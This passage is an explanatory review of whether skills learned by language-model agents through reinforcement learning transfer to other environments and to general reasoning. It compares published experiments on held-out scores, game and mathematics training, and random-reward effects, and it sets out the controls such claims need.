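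A gain in the zero-shot test shows that the agent can use its skill without further training, which is what matters to a customer who will deploy it as it is. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have learned something that becomes useful only once it knows the new controls. The learning test can detect this, but it has to include the base model for comparison, because the base model would also improve with practice. If both scores rise from 30 to 70 in 100 steps, the agent's gain isn't evidence of transfer.

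Both measures have been standard in RL for years. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, applied them to 72 versions of three Atari games. The games' original designers had created these versions by combining changes such as faster bombs and invisible enemies. Zero-shot transfer from the basic game was possible but varied greatly between versions, largely because the changes interacted. An agent that can handle fast bombs and invisible enemies separately may therefore still fail when they appear together. To test learning, agents were given a twentieth of the usual training on each new version, and earlier training helped in most cases.

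### Change the interface and the task separately

A new environment usually differs from the old one both in what the agent has to achieve and in how it reads the situation and enters its actions. Either difference could cause a drop in score. An agent that has learned to shop well may fail in a second shop only because a button is labeled "find" instead of "search".

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes a simple way to isolate the effect of the interface. A program between the agent and the environment renames the actions and translates the agent's choices back into the original names. The goals, the rewards and what each action does stay the same. If the agent uses an old name, the program returns an error, so the agent can't rely on names it has memorised.

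In a made-up example, the base model scores 30 in a shop with either the original names or new ones, while the trained agent scores 85 with the original names and 60 with the new ones. Then 25 of the 55 points gained depended on the names. The base model has to take the renamed test too, since some names may be harder for it than others.

*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) points out that an agent gets the same reward whether it searches because the task calls for it or because the word "search" always appears in that place, so the reward gives it no reason to learn the difference. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) altered tools in nine ways, for example by merging two tools into one, while checking that the same results remained possible. RL made agents robust to the alterations they had practised with and to new combinations of these, but not to new kinds of alteration. *Can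 Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied users' requests, the available actions, the observations and the subject area, and found that agents trained by RL and by supervised learning both got worse to varying degrees.

A model can score higher in other environments without making better decisions. If it only learns to write its actions in a format the program accepts, its score will rise in every environment that uses that format. Counting rejected actions before and after training shows how much of the gain could have come from formatting.

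### What older agents carried over

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* tested OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which had learned to build shelters, move ramps and lock boxes, on five new tasks. The tasks kept the same controls, observations and kinds of object, so a change of interface could not explain a failure. Baker and colleagues reset the final layer of each agent's network, then trained the network on the new task. They compared the results with those of untrained networks and agents that had practised only exploring.

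The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both controls on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked spots. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at remembering how many boxes had gone behind each wall. Most surprisingly, they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than a network that started untrained, and reached only the same score. This task closely resembles what hiders do in the game. OpenAI acknowledged that hide-and-seek training had not drastically improved performance or learning speed.

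Baker and colleagues suspect that the network could reuse what it had learned about perceiving the scene, but could not easily separate the skill of building from the situations in which it had built.

Tyo and Lipton, in *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, tested transfer between three Atari games by copying the first two or four of a trained network's five layers into a new network. The new network then trained on a game with the copied layers either frozen or free to change. The benefits varied widely and were not symmetric. Layers from Berzerk helped a network learn Krull, but layers from Krull made almost no difference in Berzerk. In River Raid, copied layers mostly did harm.

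In one of the study's tests, a network with four frozen layers from a successful River Raid agent failed to relearn River Raid, even though the original agent had a final layer that worked with them. A transfer test can therefore fail because training didn't find a way to use the knowledge, even if the knowledge was useful. The study used three games and three runs per setting, which is enough to show that transfer varies but not what determines it.

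### Five environments and two small models

Xi and colleagues measured transfer between five text environments in two Qwen2.5 language models, with three and seven billion parameters. The environments were WebShop; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it makes items from recipes as in Minecraft; ALFWorld, a simulated household; and BabyAI, a small grid world where it finds and moves objects.

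They first tested near transfer by dividing the tasks in each environment into easy and hard ones, according to how well the larger base model did on them, and training on one group at a time. Training on easy shopping requests raised the larger model's score on hard requests from 17.4 to 77.5, compared with 81.4 after training on the hard requests themselves. Across all five environments, training on easy tasks added about 40 points on hard tasks, or about 88% of the roughly 45 points gained by training on hard tasks directly. For the smaller model, the proportion was about 94%.

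The trained agents also needed fewer turns. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, for example, the smaller model needed about 4 turns per task instead of 11. Training on easy tasks and then hard ones gave the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment, so that order is worth trying but not reliably the best.

Transfer to other environments was much weaker. These are the larger model's scores after training in each environment:

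| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

To summarise such a table, let $S_{ij}$ be the score in environment $j$ after training in environment $i$, and let $S_{0j}$ be the base model's score there. With $n$ environments, the average gains are

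$$\text{held-in} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (S_{ii}-S_{0i}), \qquad \text{held-out} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}(S_{ij}-S_{0j})$$

The held-in gains are 57.9, 14.9, 47.3, 65.4 and 21.8 points, an average of 41.5. The held-out gains, averaged over the four other environments in each row, are 4.8, 5.9, 6.7, 3.1 and −3.2, an average of 3.4. Dividing 3.4 by 41.5 gives a carry-over of about 8%. For the smaller model, the averages are 50.7 and 3.3 points, so the carry-over is about 7%. Both averages weight every environment equally, so the 8% also means that training in a different environment gave about 8% of the gain from training in the target environment itself. This makes it directly comparable with the 88% for easy and hard tasks.

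Even the 8% carry-over depends heavily on BabyAI, and it falls below 4% when BabyAI is excluded as a target. Training in any other environment raised the BabyAI score, by 10.6 points on average, and these gains make up more than 60% of all held-out gains in the table. BabyAI gives partial credit, lists the valid actions at every turn, and requires little background knowledge, so a slightly more competent agent can easily score higher. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, and training elsewhere lowered scores there by 1.4 points on average.

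The average also hides one case of substantial transfer. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, about a third of what training in WebShop itself achieved. In one example from Xi and colleagues, the base model pasted the customer's whole request into the search box and got irrelevant products, while the model trained in SearchQA searched for the important details. Both environments reward good search queries. But training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2 points.

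### When practice does harm

BabyAI training cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3, a drop far too large to be explained by the choice of test tasks. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions and did poorly in WebShop because it doesn't provide one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. The smaller model's score fell in ALFWorld instead, from 13.2 to 4.5.

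Other studies suggest that agents learn habits that suit only one environment. *Gym-V* (2026), which trained models on visual tasks, found that performance fell most when training had taught a default strategy that was wrong for the new task. In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026), models that learned from a teacher trained by RL in ALFWorld picked up the teacher's habitual way of gathering information and then did worse on a different tool-use benchmark. In such cases, the agent may still have the ability it needs but apply the wrong routine.

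### Adding a second environment

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in two environments in succession, for all 20 ordered pairs. After training in the second environment, its score in the first fell by only about 2 points on average. An agent trained in WebShop and then TextCraft still scored 86.3 in WebShop.

Training an agent in one environment first did not usually lead to a better final score in a second. The agent finished higher than one trained only in the second environment in just 5 of the 20 pairs, and on average it finished 2.3 points lower. These scores are less favourable than the paper's conclusion that the agent with earlier practice does as well or better. That practice may still have made learning faster, which final scores don't measure.

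Each of the 20 agents had three environments in which it had never trained, which allows another zero-shot test. The average gain in these environments was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in one environment. The second environment therefore added almost nothing on average, although results varied widely between combinations. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the WebShop score to 53.0, while training in TextCraft and then BabyAI lowered it to 23.0. The order of training also mattered. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0.

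Finally, they trained one agent on a random mixture of tasks from all five environments, and other agents on one environment after another. Both approaches led to high scores in all five, at about the same level. This is useful to a developer who needs all five skills, but it doesn't measure transfer, because the agents had trained in every environment where they were tested.

### A study that mostly found losses

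*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment at Meta that found an effect in the opposite direction. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters, in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). They trained for 150 steps, averaged the last four saved versions, and repeated each run three times.

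The untrained model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers could not have measured a loss of skill there. They prepared two starting models instead. The first had 20 steps of RL in WebShop. The second started from the first and added a supervised warm-up on recorded attempts, which were mostly expert demonstrations in SciWorld, with some of the model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop.

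| Starting model | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After WebShop RL | No further training | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | – |
| | ALFWorld | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| | WebShop | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 | – |
| | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 | – |
| After warm-up | No further training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| | ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| | WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
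| | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Sixteen of the 18 held-out scores fell. Training in ALFWorld cut the first model's WebShop success rate from 34.4% to 15.2%. On average, that model gained about 36 points in its training environment and lost 9.5 in each of the others, a carry-over of about −27%. The warmed-up model gained about as much but lost only 4.4 points in each of the others, a carry-over of about −12%.

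The warm-up thus seems to have protected the skills it covered. Sokoban training lowered the first model's WebShop score by 19 points, but the warmed-up model's by only 4. The recorded attempts included no Sokoban, however, so training in other environments lowered the warmed-up model's Sokoban score by 2 to 5 points, while the first model's stayed about the same or rose slightly.

### What might reduce the losses

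Liu and colleagues ranked the environments by how well agents trained in them did elsewhere, then looked for properties that matched the ranking. They propose the amount of information the agent has to read at each turn, measured in characters, and the amount of planning the tasks need, measured by the average number of turns per attempt, with failures counted as the maximum of 50. SciWorld and Sokoban, which did least harm, are high or fairly high on both. ALFWorld gives short descriptions, and WebShop needs little planning. Realism and how similar an environment looks to the target seemed to matter less.

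This is only a suggestion, as the researchers largely admit. Many properties could match a ranking of only four environments. The planning measure also barely separates Sokoban (44 turns) from ALFWorld (42 turns), and it depends on how often one particular model fails.

To test the effect of the amount of information, they added irrelevant text, such as extra household objects in ALFWorld or advertisements in WebShop, to what the agent read in half of the training attempts. The tasks and rewards did not change. Of 15 held-out scores, 11 rose, 3 fell and 1 stayed the same, with an average gain of 2.8 points. For instance, the first model scored 23.8 on WebShop after ALFWorld training with the added text, compared with 15.2 after training without it. The added text lowered scores only slightly in the environments used for training.

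But 14 of the 15 scores were still lower than before training, so the distractions reduced the damage without producing positive transfer. They also test a narrower idea than the original, because they teach an agent to ignore irrelevant text, whereas a naturally rich environment contains more information that matters.

Letting the agent reason in words before each action had a larger effect. The warmed-up model trained in ALFWorld succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks with this reasoning and 1.0% without it. Agents did better with reasoning in 13 of 17 such comparisons. In Sokoban, however, the warmed-up model improved more without reasoning in the environment it trained in, by 61 points compared with 36, so a developer who looked only at that environment would have switched reasoning off. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the agents trained without reasoning were also tested without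 it, and the published baselines don't separate the harm done by training from the difficulty of acting without reasoning.

The environments that did most harm were often those where the agent had improved most, so the losses might simply have reflected how much it had learned. Liu and colleagues tested this by extending Sokoban training from 150 to 300 steps. The held-in gain nearly doubled, from about 36 to 68 points, with both starting models. Elsewhere little changed:

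| Starting model | Steps | ALFWorld | WebShop | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After WebShop RL | 150 | 20.5 | 15.0 | – |
| | 300 | 19.2 | 15.8 | – |
| After warm-up | 150 | 20.0 | 34.0 | 13.0 |
| | 300 | 17.5 | 36.9 | 9.7 |

Another 150 steps made the agent far better at Sokoban, while its held-out scores fell by an average of less than one point. A larger held-in gain therefore need not bring a larger loss on other tasks. The lack of overall improvement on those tasks is also direct evidence against the claim that more practice in one environment will eventually generalise by itself.

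### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of environments cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the studies differ even on the two environments they share:

| Starting model | WebShop score, before → after ALFWorld training | ALFWorld score, before → after WebShop training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 15.3 → 21.9 | 13.2 → 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 28.6 → 34.3 | 26.6 → 24.1 |
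| Llama, after WebShop RL | 34.4 → 15.2 | 25.8 → 10.8 |
| Llama, after warm-up | 38.3 → 30.5 | 21.9 → 17.0 |

The starting point is probably an important part of the answer. Xi and colleagues measured change from a base model that had not trained in any of the environments. The Llama model had gained nearly all its WebShop skill in the previous 20 steps of RL, so its fall from 34.4 to 15.2 is largely a loss of what it had just learned. Measured from the original Llama model, which almost never succeeded, 15.2 would count as a gain. The Qwen model forgot much less, perhaps because it had trained for longer in each environment before switching to the next. But recent RL in WebShop does not explain why the Llama model also lost 15 points in ALFWorld.

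The two studies also set up and scored the same environments differently. Only the Meta prompts listed the available actions at every turn in WebShop and ALFWorld. WebShop gave partial credit in one study and counted only complete successes in the other, so an agent that chose better products but still didn't fully meet the request would have scored higher in only one study. Meta's figures average several late versions of each agent over three runs, which makes them less dependent on a lucky result. Nobody has varied these details one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

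The studies show that a gain of 40 or 50 points in one environment can come with a small gain or a loss elsewhere. But we can't use them to estimate how much skill would carry over in other cases, because the 20 held-out scores in the Qwen table come from only five trained agents, and four or five text environments don't represent the range of work people want agents to do.

Later experiments with small models also gave mixed results. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model trained in one of six social environments at a time. Training on haggling over Craigslist items raised its score in another price negotiation from 0.17 to 0.49, but training on arranging calendars made it much worse at haggling and job interviews. *SEAL* (2026) reports that ordinary RL on one tool-use benchmark changed average scores on others by about one point. *Connect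 the Dots* (2026) found some improvement in two unfamiliar environments after training on a version of FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely, though it calls these results preliminary.

Nobody appears to have published either of the main experiments on a much larger model. *State2State* (2026) found promising transfer between environments with models of four and eight billion parameters, but says that these sizes do not cover frontier scale. A larger model might transfer more because it understands instructions better and depends less on habits learned in training. Or it might gain less because it already has most of the general skills that a small model learns from its first environment. Until someone runs the test, a developer who claims broad benefits for a large model needs to show its held-out scores.

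## Judge claims that a game or mathematics trains general reasoning

Skill transferred only weakly between the agent environments in the last section. Some researchers report much broader transfer from games and mathematics, with practice at poker or algebra improving a model's reasoning even on problems that have no obvious connection to the training. Psychologists have tested similar claims about people for more than a century, and they learned to use controls that studies of language models often lack.

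### Chess, music and memory training in people

Many nineteenth-century educators believed that Latin and geometry trained the mind as exercise trains a muscle. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions*. People practised estimating the areas of small rectangles until they were much better at it, then estimated the areas of larger rectangles and other shapes. The improvement carried over only partly. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only where the two share "identical elements", such as the same facts or procedures.

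Modern studies compare a trained group with a control group and report the difference as an effect size:

$$g = \frac{M_{\text{trained}} - M_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

Here the $M$s are the groups' average results and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If $g$ is 0.34, the average trained person does better than about 63% of the control group. Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and their colleagues combined many such studies in a series of meta-analyses:

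| Training | Skills tested | Studies included | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (2016) | Mathematics, reading, cognitive tests | All, few with active controls | 0.34 |
| Music (2020) | Cognitive tests, school subjects | No random assignment, no active control | 0.20 |
| Music (2020) | The same | After controlling for quality of design | About 0 |
| Working memory, children (2017) | Similar memory tasks | All | 0.46 |
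| Working memory, children (2017) | Other cognitive and school skills | All | 0.12 |
| Several kinds of training (2019) | Skills unlike those practised | After correcting for placebo effects and publication bias | 0 |

Children who join a chess club get extra attention, may expect to improve and may try harder on the final test. A control group that continues with ordinary lessons has none of these advantages, but an active control group has them all because it takes up a different new activity. In an experiment with 233 schoolchildren, Sala and Gobet (2017) taught chess to one group and checkers to another, while a third had ordinary lessons. They found no significant difference between the groups in mathematical problem-solving.

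Defenders of such training dispute whether the benefit is missing and, if it is, why. Au, Sheehan and colleagues (2015) combined 20 studies of a working-memory exercise in healthy adults and found a gain of 0.24 standard deviations on reasoning tests, or about 3.6 IQ points. Au, Gibson and colleagues (2020) then examined 42 studies that had both active and passive control groups and found no meaningful difference between the two groups. If that is right, placebo effects cannot explain why studies with passive controls find larger benefits. Bediou, Adams and colleagues (2018) report that playing action video games improved perception and cognition by 0.34 standard deviations more than playing other games did. Sala and colleagues also analysed video-game training, but found almost no benefit.

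Even the favourable figures are modest, and many concern skills fairly close to the practised one. There is better evidence for a general benefit from schooling, which is much broader than practice at a single skill. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) estimate that each extra year of school adds one to five IQ points.

These results are a reason for caution about language models, but they can't settle the question. An adult who takes up chess already knows how to consider alternatives and check an answer. A base model may have been trained on text that shows these habits but seldom use them, so training on a game could improve its reasoning by making it use them more often.

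### Three small games that raised mathematics scores

The most surprising claim for language models comes from self-play. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker with only three cards. One model played both sides and received a reward only at the end of each game. After 400 training steps, the researchers tested it on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics and the others in science and general knowledge. They also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The average scores were:

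| Model | Before training | After self-play | After imitating games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | 46.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | 58.3 |

The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, but the two models that had already learned to follow instructions or reason at length gained only 1.4 and 2. Kuhn poker alone accounted for most of the improvement, raising the smallest model's score to 43.4. The training probably made the model use abilities it already had, since a three-card game seems unlikely to contain that much mathematics.

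Most of what looks like transfer between games may likewise be the ability to follow rules and give a usable answer, which ordinary instruction training also teaches. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the untrained base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games, while a program that moved at random won 24.5%. Game training raised the average win rate over six games, three of them new to the model, from 18.7% to 59.5%. But an instruction-tuned model without the game training averaged 57.6%. In Pig Dice, one of the new games, the base model won 0.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model won 97.6%.

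Liu and colleagues checked some other explanations. Training against a random opponent made performance collapse, and training against a fixed model helped at first and then stopped helping. They conclude that the opponent's steady improvement matters. This is good evidence that self-play is a better way to train on these games, but we can learn little from a control group that collapsed about how much of the gain any other successful training would produce. Measuring that would require training the same models for as long on a different text task with the same answer format.

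### Arcade games and questions about pictures

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a more useful control. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images and text, on two games. In Snake, the model sees a 10×10 board with two snakes and names the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it sees two views of an object and decides whether the object has turned 90 or 180 degrees. Each game supplied 36,000 training examples. In both, a correct answer earned 1 point and a correctly formatted response another 0.1.

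They then varied the Snake training and tested the model on three groups of benchmarks, which contained no Snake:

| Training | Visual mathematics | Arithmetic about 3D scenes | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
| RL on Snake | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 |
| RL on Snake, without reasoning hints | 48.0 | 80.4 | 50.1 |
| RL on Snake, with random moves as the "correct" answers | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
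| Supervised training on Snake | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 |

With random answers, the gain almost disappeared in two groups and shrank from 10.2 to 2.7 points in the third. This result, the strongest evidence in the study, shows that the model needed informative rewards from the game and that more practice at writing formatted responses was not enough.

However, about 70% of the total improvement across the three groups came from the questions about 3D scenes, and only 4% from visual mathematics. Six other models trained from the same base on other reasoning data scored between 65 and 83 on the 3D questions, compared with the base model's 54.9. Many kinds of reasoning training evidently improve scores on these questions, so the result doesn't show that Snake teaches anything other training doesn't. The prompts also contained hints written by GPT-4o, such as advice to find the nearest apple by adding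 horizontal and vertical distances. Without these hints, the gain in visual mathematics was 0.3 points.

Xie and colleagues also report that their model, after training on both games, beat a mathematics-trained model by 28.7 points on geometry. This comparison is misleading because the geometry score averages two benchmarks, and on one of them the mathematics-trained model scored 3.8, while the untrained base model scored 45.6. A drop that large looks more like a problem with reading the model's answers than a loss of geometric ability. On the other benchmark, the mathematics-trained model scored higher, 53.1 to 51.0.

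### What mathematics training improves

Mathematics is a more common training ground for reasoning than games. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. One copy learned by RL, with rewards for correct answers. Another learned by supervised training on correct solutions that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had written out at length. Each figure below is the average of four benchmarks:

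| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised training | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Both copies improved greatly at mathematics. On the other language tasks, which included conversation and following instructions, supervised training cut the score by more than half while RL raised it. Huan and colleagues saw a similar difference between the two methods in an audit of more than 20 published models, though those models also differed in size and training data.

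Part of the explanation is that RL changed the model less. On one test of instruction-following, the divergence between the trained model's word probabilities and the base model's was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after supervised training on solutions without long reasoning. In one example, where the prompt asked for a resignation email, the RL model's choice of words differed noticeably from the base model's at 14 places and the supervised model's at 158. Many of the supervised model's changed words were expressions such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which belong in a worked mathematics solution.

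Two thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from ACPBench, a set of planning questions, where RL raised the score from 10.7 to 65.4. Supervised training raised it about as far, to 68.6. ACPBench as published consists of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so a score of 10.7 is worse than guessing, and the base model must often have failed to give an answer the grader could read. On the other three benchmarks, RL raised the average by 9.5 points and supervised training by 0.9. The RL model improved by 15 points on graduate-level science questions and 11 on programming, so some skill probably did transfer to those subjects.

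Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index that makes this problem worse. For each group of benchmarks, they average the relative gains, $(\text{new}-\text{old})/\text{old}$, and divide by the average for mathematics. The rise from 10.7 to 65.4 on ACPBench counts as a gain of 511%, while the 15-point gain in science counts as 35%. Without ACPBench, the RL model's index for other reasoning would fall from about 80% to about 15%. Anyone comparing models by such an index should first check whether one very low starting score produced most of it.

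In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested whether training in each of six domains improved performance in the others. The domains were mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program does, and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose after training in other domains, especially on the easier benchmarks. Scores in the other three domains hardly rose unless the model trained on them directly.

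Cheng and colleagues suggest that the first three domains were common in the models' pretraining text, so the models already knew a lot about them and almost any RL could make the models use that knowledge. This explanation fits the results, but it was proposed afterwards and rests on only six domains, and nobody outside the company that built Qwen knows exactly what the pretraining text contained. If it is right, a rise in mathematics scores is particularly weak evidence that training on something else improves general reasoning, because almost any training would raise those scores.

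Mathematics training also did little for unfamiliar puzzles. On zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to work out who owns what from a list of clues, two 7-billion-parameter models trained mainly on mathematics scored about 1 out of 100. A model of the same size trained on all six domains, including such puzzles, scored 39. Harder mathematics did not clearly help with other skills either. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a broad set of mathematics problems with a harder selection, the score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but the score on a basic programming test fell from 82.3 to 73.1.

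Experiments from 2026 disagree about whether mathematics is special. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated guaranteed minimum accuracies for transfer between four domains. Nine of the 12 pairs of training and test domains improved on the base model, and mathematics was the only training domain that helped all the others. But among the visual tasks in *Gym-V*, geometry transferred less than any other category and sometimes lowered scores elsewhere. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles and found that training in other domains interfered more with mathematics and science than with logic and puzzles. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that familiar domains benefit from training on almost anything.

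### Gains from random rewards

A mathematics score can also rise when the training rewards contain no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 percentage points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, about three quarters as much, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points.

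Random rewards should push the model in no particular direction on average, but Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's method of keeping updates small introduces a bias. The algorithm stops rewarding a change once a word's probability has moved too far from its value at the start of the round. If that starting value is $p$ and the limit is 20%, an upward push loses its effect at $1.2p$ and a downward push at $0.8p$.

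If a word has a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08. No probability can exceed 1, so this limit never blocks updates that raise the word's probability, while updates that lower it stop having an effect at 0.72. If a word has a probability of 0.02, both limits apply, at 0.024 and 0.016. Over many updates with random rewards, the model therefore does more of what it already tended to do. Qwen2.5-Math often wrote out its reasoning as computer code, which it could not run, and its answers were more often correct when it did so. Training with random rewards increased the share of responses containing code from 65% to over 90%.

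Other researchers doubt that this is the whole explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of the gain to memory and to the model getting used to the test's prompt format. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when shown the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark the models could not have seen, only correct rewards brought stable improvement. A third group argues that the bias from the limit is too small to matter and that the result depends on how strong the model already is.

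For judging transfer, the existence of the effect matters more than which explanation is right. If a developer trains a model on a card game and its MATH-500 score rises by 20 points, the game may have taught it to reason, or the training may only have strengthened a habit that random rewards would also have strengthened. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also replaces the problems themselves with random tokens. Under random rewards, the result for an OLMo-2 model depended sharply on whether the meaningless text came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

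In the original experiments, random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo-2 models or made them worse, and even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle. The risk depends on what a model already does well, so developers have to check for it with the model and benchmark they are using.

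### The controls a claim should come with

Several cheap checks would rule out most of these alternatives:

- **A different task, with everything else the same.** This is the equivalent of an active control group. *GlyphBench* (2026) compares game training with training on mathematics and on programming, starting from the same model and using the same test problems and scoring.
- **Random rewards in the same environment.** The gain over this run shows what the model learned from the rewards.
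- **A second family of models**, preferably one that gains nothing from random rewards on the benchmark.
- **A well-prompted base model.** Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by RL should at least beat its base model when the latter gets a few solved examples in the prompt, which costs nothing.
- **A fair reading of the answers.** The usual evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math looks for a letter elsewhere in the response if the extracted answer to a multiple-choice question isn't one, as *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes. A grader without that step can mark the same response wrong.
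- **New test problems**, written after the model's pretraining ended.

The four main studies each meet only some of these standards:

| Study | Models trained | Control for uninformative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, text games | Qwen and Llama families | Random opponent, but not random rewards |
| Xie and colleagues, arcade games | One Qwen model | Random answers |
| Huan and colleagues, mathematics | One Qwen model, plus an audit of other groups' models | None reported |
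| Cheng and colleagues, six domains | Two Qwen models | None reported |

The study with the best control for rewards used only one model. The study that trained both model families found its smallest gains in a Llama model and a model that already reasoned at length. Cheng and colleagues tried to exclude improvements in following instructions by training every model until its score levelled off. This makes the trained models easier to compare with one another, but each one's gain over the base model still includes any improvement in following instructions.

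### Why a high score after long practice is weak evidence

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made a more general objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). With unlimited practice or built-in knowledge, a developer can buy as much skill as they like at any fixed task. Chollet therefore proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. In simplified form, each task contributes

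$$\frac{\text{skill reached}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

where generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system has practised. If two agents reach the same skill on equally difficult tests with the same prior knowledge, the one that needed a hundredth of the practice is the more intelligent. The formula is hard to apply to language models because nobody can say how much relevant knowledge a model took from its pretraining text. But it explains why a curve that climbs with practice is the wrong kind of evidence for general ability, since more practice increases the denominator as well as the skill.

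In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever applied the same idea to RL by comparing two programming students. One has practised for 100 hours, while the other has practised for 10,000, worked through every problem and memorised every technique. Sutskever thinks today's models are an even more extreme version of the second student, because developers gather every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He adds that developers often choose training tasks based partly on which benchmarks they want to do well on.

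Practice makes a high score weaker evidence of general talent, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 10% of students have a general talent for programming. With 100 hours of practice, half of the talented students and 2% of the others reach the top level. A student who gets there then has about a 74% chance of being talented. With 10,000 hours, 95% of the talented students and 60% of the others get there, and the chance falls to about 15%. It falls because the extra practice lets many more untalented students reach the top level.

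The comparison therefore means only that competition scores can't show whether practice on competition problems improved general ability.

### Habits that could carry over

Narrow training could plausibly help widely, and Thorndike and Woodworth's account predicts this. A language model solves both poker and algebra problems by writing out steps in words. If training on poker teaches it to consider each case, calculate what each option is worth and check the result, those habits are elements that the two tasks share.

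Liu and colleagues looked for such habits by having GPT-4.1 classify 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked by cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics solutions, which makes sense because fewer mathematics problems call for it. Similar percentages don't prove that a habit transferred from games to mathematics, because the model may already have worked by cases in mathematics before it played any games. A better test would measure how much the habit increased in mathematics and whether solutions that used it were more often correct.

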